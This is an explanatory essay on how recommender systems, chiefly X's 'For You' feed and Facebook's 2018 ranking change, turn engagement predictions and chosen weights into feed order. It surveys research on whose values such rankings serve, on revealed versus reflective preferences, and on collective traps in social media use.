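# Recommender systems and the values they optimise: manipulation, personal autonomy and platform accountability

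## How does a recommender system decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for a particular user. Recommenders grew out of the "collaborative filtering" systems of the 1990s, which looked for patterns across many users, such as people who bought one product also buying another. They now choose much of what people see on social media, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) distinguish recommenders from search engines, which need a query and whose results tend to differ much less from one person to the next. Because a recommender can work without a query, it can show people news about events they have not heard of and so could not search for.

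Every recommender needs an objective, the quantity its builders designed it to maximise. Online shops can aim fairly directly at revenue or profit, while subscription services need customers to stay. Social media platforms mostly aim at engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and they often run a separate recommender with a different objective for advertisements. Disputes over manipulation, addictive feeds and platform liability tend to concern the choice of objective and the system that pursues it. The best-documented large system is the "For You" feed of X, formerly Twitter, because the company published part of its ranking code in 2023 and a much fuller version in 2026.

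### Candidates and predictions

A platform has too many posts to examine each one closely for every user, so it first makes a rough selection that takes little computation. On X, this step cuts millions of posts to a few thousand candidates, according to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. X (2026) says in its documentation that one component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows and another searches the rest of the platform. The second component uses a model trained on past behaviour to represent the user and each post as lists of numbers, then fetches the posts that best match the user. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. This stage gets less public attention than the scoring, but a post dropped here cannot be shown.

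The system then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk through the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty separate predictions for each candidate. They include how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute the author or report the post, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, produces all of these numbers. None of them is a prediction of quality or relevance as such. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates.

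### The scoring formula

Sixty predictions do not yet make an order. To get one, the system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … and so on for every predicted reaction.

The score of item *i* for user *u* is Σ wₐ · P(a | u, i), where *a* runs over the possible reactions, P is the predicted probability of each and wₐ is its weight. Reactions that signal displeasure have negative weights. Any prediction that is not a probability, such as expected viewing time, is also weighted and added to the sum.

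The choice of weights can change which post a user sees first. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 3% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.03 + 0.90 = 0.93, so B ranks first. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first. B overtakes A once a comment counts for more than 1.4 likes. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the order depends on somebody's decision about how much a comment is worth compared with a like. That decision is a value judgement, even if it is stored as a technical setting. It is also crude, because a furious comment counts the same as a grateful one.

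### After the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces five further adjustments that X's August 2026 code makes between the weighted sum and the final order. Several of them compensate for the model scoring posts one at a time.

If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the system puts the post's score in a narrow band just above zero, below every other post. It may also move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up towards slots 15 and 16 of the feed. When several posts come from the same author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts that the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts that the user does follow. Finally, the system reorders posts near the top of the list for variety, which can put lower-scoring posts above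 higher-scoring ones.

Fifty posts remain after this, and the user receives 35. The extra posts are needed because a separate set of visibility rules, stricter for posts by strangers, can still remove some. The advertising system may then reorder posts so that ads appear next to suitable content. So even when a platform has published its weights, they do not fully determine what the user sees first.

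### Who sets the weights

People at the platform set the weights. In X's code, the weights are constants in a configuration file, and the model learns only the probabilities. Platforms usually choose between two sets of weights with a live A/B test. The platform randomly assigns users to two groups and ranks one group's feeds with the current weights and the other's with the proposed ones. After some days or weeks, it compares the groups on a few main measures, such as time spent or the share of users who come back each day. If the proposed weights improve these measures, the platform applies them to everyone.

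Random assignment makes this a good way to find out how a change affects the measures, but choosing the headline measures and how long to wait before reading them is still a value judgement. A two-week test will miss users who grow tired of the new feed after six months. Stray and colleagues observe that recommenders in general have difficulty with long-term outcomes, even at subscription services whose income depends on those outcomes. On social networks, if new weights lead people in one group to write angrier posts, people in the other group will read those posts too, so the comparison will understate the effect.

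X's code shows signs of this kind of testing. Some of the settings that help new authors vary by experiment group. Another mechanism can sort pairs of posts and viewers into a hundred stable buckets so that X can withhold a fixed percentage as a comparison, although that percentage is zero by default. The published numbers are therefore best read as a baseline, and any particular user's feed may differ from it.

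One change to the weights has a public explanation. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that X's former head of product said the reply prediction had been promoting ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke. X responded by raising the value of a predicted reply when the post comes from a friend. The former product head described this as a fifteenfold boost, but the code adds a bonus of 15 to the normal reply weight of 5, for a total of 20, four times the usual value. The bonus applies only to original posts when the poster and the user follow each other, and it does little for a friend's post that the user is unlikely to answer.

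### What X's published weights show

Twitter's 2023 code release let outsiders put numbers into the formula for a platform of this size for the first time. However, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), called the code "highly redacted", and the release did not include the trained models or the data behind them. The ranking model of the time predicted 15 kinds of engagement. *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. *Understanding the X Algorithm*, from Tweet Hunter, a company that sells tools to people who post on X, lists most of the other weights. The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

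X published its code again in January 2026, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* found that the release showed the system's structure but not how it valued content. X released the actual weights on 13 August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays an interview in which X's Keith Coleman predicted that people would be "fairly shocked" at how much the company was releasing. The August figures below come from Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), which took them from the code. The early December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on each release by Mick, an X user. A dash means that these sources give no figure.

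| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to a mutual follower's original post | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (joint weight with block and mute) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
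| Blocking the author | see above | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | see above | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The −234 weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected them the next day in a note added to the code, which also put the probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like, on average. At exactly a thousandth, the report term would subtract 0.234 for every 0.5 the like term adds, so on average predicted reports cancel less than half of what predicted likes add.

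This complicates the claim that the weights express values. Part of each weight corrects for rarity, because a reaction that almost never happens needs a large multiplier to have any effect. A reaction's contribution to the ranking is its weight times its typical probability, and X has published only the weights in any detail. In the August code, copying a link has forty times the weight of a like, which probably reflects both a deliberate preference for posts that people pass on and how rarely anyone copies a link.

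Only the ratios between weights affect the order, so doubling every weight would also leave every feed unchanged. Mick reports that "not interested" now lowers a post's score more, which is true relative to the weight of a reply to a friend or a copied link. Relative to a like, the penalty has shrunk since August, from 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times, because the weight of a like has risen faster.

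The treatment of viewing time has changed more clearly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the fact that the 2023 algorithm apparently did not predict whether a user would merely pause on a post, because people linger on things they would never endorse. The August 2026 code adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second of predicted viewing time. At face value, ten expected seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like, though the way the model scales its predictions could alter that comparison.

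X keeps changing the weights, and the one for "Not interested" has had at least five values since August. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and it says that predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count towards its rank. Mick could not confirm that this was already in force, because the last switch is missing from the public code. More generally, outsiders cannot tell from a repository what X's servers are running.

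### Learning from its own output

The system bases its predictions on users' past reactions, but users could only react to what it had shown them. This creates a feedback loop in which reactions to one set of posts become training data, and the retrained model picks the next set. If a user replies to a couple of political quarrels, the estimated chance of a reply to such posts goes up, so the system shows more of them and the user has more occasions to reply. Meanwhile, the system collects little evidence about the user's interest in the gardening posts it stopped showing. The user will appear in the data to be strongly interested in politics, partly because of the earlier rankings.

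Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* explains that X's model has learned what counts as interesting from past likes, replies and reposts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a Stanford-led study which found that the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest and shows more of it.

Position bias, the tendency to pick what is listed first, makes the records less reliable still. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Ranking Effect* with 585 American Reddit users. Each participant saw screenshots of Reddit's "popular" feed, with ten posts in each, and chose one to three posts to read further. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions so that differences between the posts could not explain differences between positions. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 lowered its odds of selection by about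 40%, which means a post with a 30% chance at the top would have about a 20% chance lower down. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice, and they did not rate the lower posts as less relevant, less trustworthy or worse made.

Those ratings matter for recommenders because they show that people chose the top posts more often without thinking them any better. A system that treats clicks as a measure of appeal will therefore mistake the effect of a post's position for the appeal of the post itself. It will then rank the post high again, which is the rich-get-richer pattern that Chan and colleagues warn of. The experiment used still images and required participants to choose something, so the effect could well be a different size on a live, personalised feed. It would be surprising if it vanished there, though, because a real feed is much longer.

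Engineers can reduce the problem by estimating how much attention each slot gets and discounting the clicks accordingly, or by showing some posts that the model would not have picked and seeing how users respond. X's lift for little-known authors is a version of the second method, and by December it covered accounts with up to 50,000 followers. But the lifted post appears at around slot 16, where fewer people will look at it, and X uses early likes to decide which new post gets the trial.

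## Whose values does the ranking serve?

A ranking formula affects more people than the user who scrolls through the result, so when Stray and colleagues drew up a list of values for recommenders, one of the questions they asked was "valuable to whom?" The company that runs the recommender needs it to make money or keep users coming back. Creators, sellers and hosts supply the items and depend on the ranking for an audience. It can also affect people who have never opened the app, for instance when recommendations send crowds of visitors to a once obscure village.

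Stray and colleagues list 32 values under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values. The values include privacy, mental health, awe, labour and tradition. The list draws on earlier compilations and a workshop of people from civil society, industry and universities, almost all based in the United States. Several of the co-authors worked for Meta, Google or Spotify. Profit is not on the list, although Stray and colleagues accept that every recommender has to be useful to its operator by some measure.

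Many of these values conflict. A platform that infers a user's illness could point her to early help, but she may not want it to make that inference. Even when everyone wants the same thing, they may want it for different reasons. Users of a music service want diversity because they tire of similar songs, while the service wants lesser-known artists to get enough plays to stay. In news, society may want diversity so that citizens come across opposing views. An engineer would have to measure each kind of diversity differently, since a playlist can cover ten genres and still leave out every lesser-known artist.

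Milano, Taddeo and Floridi start from harms instead. Their six areas of concern, as listed by Genovesi, Kaesling and Robbins (2023) in *Recommender Systems*, are inappropriate content, privacy violations, threats to autonomy and personal identity, opacity, unfairness, and negative effects on society. These overlap heavily with the longer list. But a list of harms gives an engineer less guidance, because an engineer who knows that a news feed should not promote false stories still has to decide which true stories to rank first. Stray and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids "bad" without also defining "good", since the system needs an objective.

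### From income to objective

The objective usually starts from how the company earns money. Advertising income is roughly the number of users multiplied by the minutes each one spends, the ads shown per minute and the price of an ad. A recommender of posts has most influence over the first two, so its builders aim for engagement and return visits. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that in 2020 Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue by selling users' attention to advertisers.

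A subscriber who watches two hours a month pays the same as one who watches sixty, so a subscription service earns nothing directly from extra viewing. It needs people to renew. But a renewal comes only once a month or once a year, after hundreds of recommendations, and is weak evidence of whether any one of them was good. Viewing time is a tempting proxy because the service can measure it every evening.

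Sales commission gives the most direct route from income to ranking:

expected commission = probability of a sale × price × commission rate

Suppose a booking site takes a 15% commission on each booking. A traveller has a 10% chance of booking room A at €80 and a 7% chance of booking room B at €150. The site's expected commission is €1.20 from room A and about €1.58 from room B, so a site that maximises commission ranks B first, although the traveller is more likely to book A. B stays first until the chance of the traveller booking it falls below about 5.3%.

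All three kinds of company first have to offer something that people want. A feed of irrelevant posts holds nobody's attention, and a site that buries every suitable room loses the booking. Most of the improvement from a random order to a decent one therefore benefits both the company and its users. Their interests diverge when the company can choose among several relevant items and gains by picking the one that keeps the user up past midnight or costs her another €70. Even then, the company has a commercial reason for restraint. As a Facebook employee said in an internal training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But this incentive protects only users who notice the harm and are able to leave.

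### Booking a room

Genovesi and colleagues use a holiday-accommodation platform to illustrate how many people one ranking can affect, though they do not measure any effects. The traveller wants a suitable room at a fair price and will mostly consider the first few results. If the predictions are poor, or someone has skewed them towards another business's goals, she ends up with a room that does not match what she wanted. Messages urging her to book before the room goes can also rush her into a choice.

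Hosts want bookings and the same chance of getting them as other hosts. The ranking may work less well for people of a particular gender, nationality or language, which can disadvantage hosts as well as travellers. An affected host may never find out, because she sees only that her room isn't being booked. If the system learns from past bookings, her lack of bookings then counts as evidence that travellers do not want her room.

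The platform needs both groups, and on some matters all three agree. For example, only the scammer gains from a fake listing. Genovesi and colleagues ask whether such a platform could also harm the city's residents by pushing up rents or leaving fewer flats for long-term tenants. A tenant who has to move out does not search for a room on the site, so her loss does not appear in the data the recommender learns from. The platform's existence probably affects her more than the way it ranks listings, but the ranking could matter too. If whole flats rank higher than spare rooms because they bring in more commission, more owners will have reason to let flats to tourists.

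### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has at times named the values behind its feed. In *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016), it promised to put posts from friends and family towards the top and said the feed should also inform people. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the ranking would also favour posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that research had found passive viewing to be worse for well-being than contact with other people. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

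Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using the service. According to KEYT, an American broadcaster, the company drew up the plan quickly that December.

Facebook scored interactions with points. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction (including the angry face), a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook weighted reactions more heavily than likes because it took them as a sign of a stronger emotional impression.

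Under this system, four significant comments outweigh 100 likes. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If only a tenth of those comments counted as significant, they were worth 48,000 likes before any multiplier. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that divisive posts were going viral while its pieces on self-care and animals did poorly.

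The change did much of what the company needed. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Posts from close contacts were also more trustworthy and meant more to users, according to one internal memo. However, in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse. The data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula rewarded. Publishers lost traffic in the first half of 2018, with falls of 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at Breitbart. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

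Some of this evidence is weak. Peretti wanted his traffic back, and a party that has become more hostile has reason to blame an algorithm. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the Catalan crisis of autumn 2017, before the new ranking. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that researchers saw a shift towards the end of 2018 but said they could not establish its cause without access to the algorithm.

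One part of Facebook's ranking formula raised posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In Facebook's early tests, weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and the company made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, then proposed extending it to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions, a measure Facebook had introduced two years earlier as a proxy for well-being.

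The company's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In a longer statement in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company added that meaningful engagement with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative. Both points could be true, but neither addresses the narrower complaint of Facebook's own data scientists that the formula rewarded anger and that publishers and parties had adapted to it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing it. He said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that Facebook had begun to rely less on engagement for political posts in 2021 because the downsides outweighed the benefits.

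### Should an algorithm judge what is good?

In the chapter "Recommending Ourselves to Death", Scott Robbins argues that people must decide how the world ought to be, and that algorithms may at most help them get there. Better ranking weights would therefore not satisfy him. His main concern is with judgements about people, such as whom to hire or how risky an offender is, but he extends the argument to news and video.

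Robbins thinks four things distort such judgements when a machine makes them. A learning system takes its standards from the past, which is how Amazon's experimental hiring tool came to favour men. It can use only what a machine can read, so a two-year gap in a CV may count against someone who spent those years looking after a dying relative. It also needs a proxy for "good", such as what people order, but ordering the French fries an app recommends does not show that they were better for the person than broccoli. Finally, it gives no reasons, whereas someone whose friend told her to quit her job would ask why and judge the reasons before acting.

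He also worries that people will absorb the algorithm's standards. Suppose a hiring committee picks five candidates out of twenty and the algorithm picks five others. The committee may decide the algorithm is wrong, or it may revise its idea of a good candidate without noticing.

One objection is that human judgement is opaque too. Robbins mentions a study in which judges gave harsher sentences before lunch, though no judge gives hunger as a reason. He replies that a court can change its schedule once it knows about the problem, and that a judge bears moral and legal responsibility for a sentence, which a machine cannot do. He adds that if machines only reproduce human failings, there is little reason to accept their economic costs and environmental harm.

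This is persuasive for hiring and sentencing, where a person can do the job and owes the candidate or defendant an explanation. It is harder to apply to a feed, because no editor could sort millions of posts separately for every user. The realistic alternative to a learned ranking is a simple rule such as newest first, which also embodies values. It favours people who post often or are awake at the same hours as the reader, and it will put a friend's news of a birth below forty later posts from a shop. Any list puts something first, so somebody has to decide what deserves to be there, even if only by choosing the rule.

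Robbins could accept most of this, since he concedes that human editors have biases of their own. He could also point out that anyone can state the newest-first rule in a sentence and argue with it, while nobody can do the same for a neural network's predictions. That is a good argument for rankings that people can inspect and contest, but it does not show that algorithms should never be used to make value judgements, because any ordering of a feed requires one.

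The Facebook case fits Robbins's account only in part. People chose the values 1, 5 and 30, people reported the side effects, and a person turned down the wider fix. The value judgement stayed with people at one company rather than passing to a machine, and the users and publishers affected had no say. But James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire, which is close to what Robbins fears.

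Machidon (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorethics* that recommenders reduce a person to a profile of measurable behaviour. Machidon concludes that building ethical principles into the algorithm is necessary but insufficient, and calls for regulation and education as well. Recommenders do reduce people in this way, but any personalised ranking has to do so to some degree, so the criticism offers little help in choosing between personalised rankings.

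### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

Platforms can answer critics by arguing that people keep coming back, so the service must be good for them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested that inference with more than 1,000 American college students.

Economists usually value a platform by asking how much a user would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else stays. But being off a platform may be unpleasant because everyone else is on it. Suppose a student is 10 points worse off using Instagram than she would be if it did not exist, and 30 points worse off if she is the only one of her friends not using it. She will use it, and would want compensation worth 20 points to quit alone, but she would also give up 10 points for nobody to have it.

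Bursztyn and colleagues write a person's well-being as u(x, X), where x is 1 if she uses the platform and 0 if not, and X is the share of other people who use it. They set u(0, 0), her well-being when nobody uses it, to zero. If access is free, its value to her is u(1, X) − u(0, X), and the value of the platform's existence is u(1, X). She is in a "product market trap" if the value of access is positive but the value of the platform's existence is negative. This can happen only if u(0, X) is negative, meaning that other people's use makes her worse off when she doesn't use the platform.

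To measure both quantities, the researchers offered students real money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Each student repeatedly chose between keeping the account and giving it up for various sums. A computer set the actual offer, and students could receive it only if they had said they would accept less, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. The researchers first asked about leaving alone, then about leaving when they had also offered money to all the other participating students at the same university. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to leave together.

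| Users' answers for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted when others have also had an offer | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

The difference between the first and third rows is the cost of being left out. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave, so the cost of being the only one off the platform for four weeks was $79. For Instagram, it was $53. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would have paid something to have the others deactivate it. For Instagram, the figure was 56%, based on only 25 people.

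When the researchers put the same questions to users of map and navigation apps, they placed a clearly positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% preferred a world without them. This suggests that the students were not simply expressing a dislike of technology. The researchers also asked those who preferred a world without TikTok or Instagram why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

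The exact figures are uncertain, partly because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part, so the share among all the users approached was probably nearer 47%. The collective deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and students asked about Instagram put the chance of that at around 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, so these doubts may have made the result look less negative than it is.

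In the money-based test, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its existence, but in Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*, only 33% of users say they would prefer a world without it. The gap may arise because a month off that everyone takes together appeals to people who would want TikTok back afterwards. Some of the authors also have a commercial interest because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take such breaks together.

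Even by the lower figures, a third of TikTok users and close to half of Instagram users wish the platform did not exist. Their continued use is poor evidence that they benefit from it. The experiment did not isolate the effect of ranking from that of the whole platform. However, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in this position can raise demand by making it worse to stay away, as X does by blocking full threads for people without an account. They also suggest, but did not test, that feeds and notifications may favour whatever people would most hate to miss. Such a ranking would look successful in an ordinary A/B test, because more users would come back each day.

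## Do clicks show what people want?

Some of the students who wished TikTok did not exist kept using it because they feared missing out. That does not explain why someone lies awake for two hours watching videos her friends will never mention, when she could put the phone down at any point, and regrets it in the morning. A recommender that learns from viewing time will still treat those two hours as a sign that she wanted to watch, and will rank similar videos higher the next night.

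### Three kinds of preference

Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from a person's behaviour, for example that she wanted to see a video because she watched it to the end. Stated preferences are what she says she wants when asked. Reflective preferences are what she would endorse after thinking it over, including what she wants to want. All three can differ. A woman might watch celebrity gossip every evening, tell a survey that she would like more science, and decide on reflection that gossip is a good way to end a working day.

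The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that an observer cannot learn what a person prefers from their choices alone. Brown (2026) illustrates this in *Recommended Selves* with the example of a smoker. Someone who sees him light a cigarette cannot tell whether he is enjoying a small reward or is ashamed of having bought another packet. Sen wanted economists to also use other information, including introspection and discussion.

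Brown then imagines a person who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whatever the reason she stopped scrolling. She may like such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught her eye even though she thinks it a waste of time and would have preferred the one she skipped, or something else entirely. She may have watched because she hated it, or stopped scrolling because her husband started talking to her.

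More data would help with some of these problems. Viewers are presumably interrupted during gardening videos about as often as during political ones, so the effects of interruptions cancel out over thousands of views. More data would not correct for hate-watching, because some kinds of video provoke it far more than others.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of what it means to want to want something. A first-order desire is a desire for a thing, such as a cigarette or another video. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing not to crave cigarettes. Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug because he craves it but wishes that the craving did not move him to act. Someone who saw only his behaviour could infer that he craves the drug but would not learn of this wish.

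Brown concludes that recommenders that rely on behaviour frustrate second-order desires by design. This seems too strong, since people also act on these desires when they mute an account or delete an app. But such acts are much rarer than views, and a system that learns mostly from views will learn mostly about first-order desires.

Economists have long known that people's choices don't always show what they want, and have proposed repairs. Some exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Others try to "launder" preferences by correcting for known biases, or take account of preferences about preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that every repair depends on a judgement from outside the theory, because a list of choices does not show which of them were addictive or biased. They are right, but their own proposal needs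 the same judgement, since it has to separate lasting values from addictions and passing fads.

### Two selves and one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the problem mathematically. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely have assumed that the guest wanted more. The model deliberately leaves out the profit motive. Its platform tries only to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

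Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and she sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next without making a decision. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever she could be doing instead, per item.
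- *q*, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

A session has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. During the unwanted part she gains nothing and still gives up *W* per item. This leads to two formulas:

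expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows roughly how sessions turn out, so the user opens the app only if the expected net value is positive.

When *p* is zero, the unwanted part disappears and a longer session means the user wanted more. This is the case where it makes sense to infer preferences from behaviour. When *p* is above zero, a session can lengthen because the items hold her interest longer or because she finds it harder to stop. The first raises her net value and the second lowers it, but the platform cannot tell which happened from the length of the session.

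Suppose a short feed holds a user for 20 minutes and gives her 10 units of value, while a long feed holds her for 60 minutes and gives her 19. If she could have gained 0.3 units per minute from other activities, the short feed has a net value of 10 − 6 = 4 and the long feed 19 − 18 = 1. She would be better off with the short feed, but if the platform offers only the long one, she still opens it because its net value is above zero. The long feed lets the platform show her three times as much advertising, and it easily wins a test that compares time spent.

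The long feed could produce these numbers even if its videos were no worse. She might want only the first 20 minutes, enjoy them almost twice as much as the short feed, and then spend 40 minutes watching things she got nothing from. If she could leave after 20 minutes, her net value would be 19 − 6 = 13, far more than she gets from either feed now. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat a break reminder as an item with low moreishness, which gives the reflective self a chance to leave; autoplay has the opposite effect.

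If a platform raises only the moreishness of its content, engagement will climb and then collapse. Starting from the short feed, the platform could lengthen the session from 20 minutes to about 33, at which point the user's net value reaches zero. At 34 minutes, she would stop opening the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that, along this path, engagement peaks at the setting where the user gets no net benefit, so in their model the most engaged user may also be the closest to quitting.

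They also prove that the feed with the most engagement can differ from the best feed for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span but less value per item, like a series of ten instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second case involves no impulsive behaviour, since the user just needs longer to get what she came for.

Engagement is a good guide, on the other hand, if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Let α be the highest moreishness of any available feed, and suppose that the average value of an item always lies within β of some common figure v₀. If *T* is the expected session length on the feed that is best for the user, then maximising engagement costs her at most

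2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

When α is 0.1 and β is close to zero, the loss is at most about a ninth of the value of one item. So the model does not support a general case against engagement. It suggests that engagement could work well for lectures and badly for gossip clips on the same platform.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out which kind of content it has by counting users as well as minutes. In the example above, the short feed attracts anyone whose minutes are worth less than 0.5 units, while the long feed attracts only those whose minutes are worth less than about 0.32. With the long feed, busier people would drop out, and the platform would see longer sessions among fewer users. However, fear of missing out could hide this signal by keeping people on a platform that does them no good.

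The model's main weakness is its assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. A man who thinks he should follow politics more closely may be wrong about what is good for him, and his evenings with cat videos may be the better choice. The model also treats tastes as fixed, although a recommender may change them, and it assumes that people can predict how a session will go. If they underestimate how long they will stay, they may open a feed whose net value is negative, so the harm could be greater than the model allows.

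### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Data are needed to test whether engagement and welfare diverge in the ways that models describe. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users about the tweets in their own feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

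The table shows the difference between the engagement ranking and the newest-first feed, measured in standard deviations of the newest-first feed's scores. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
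| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The first five rows alone do not prove that the ranking served users badly, because some people like angry tweets. The last two rows are more informative. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those they would have seen in a newest-first feed. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement did carry some information about what people wanted. But 0.06 is a very small improvement for a personalised system over sorting by time of posting. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

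Milli and colleagues expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that contented users come back. Readers reported more happiness but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. GPT-4's judgments of the tweets showed a similar pattern of anger and hostility. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered one point in time under an older version of the algorithm. The stated preferences were also quick yes-or-no answers to tweets, which people might revise after some thought.

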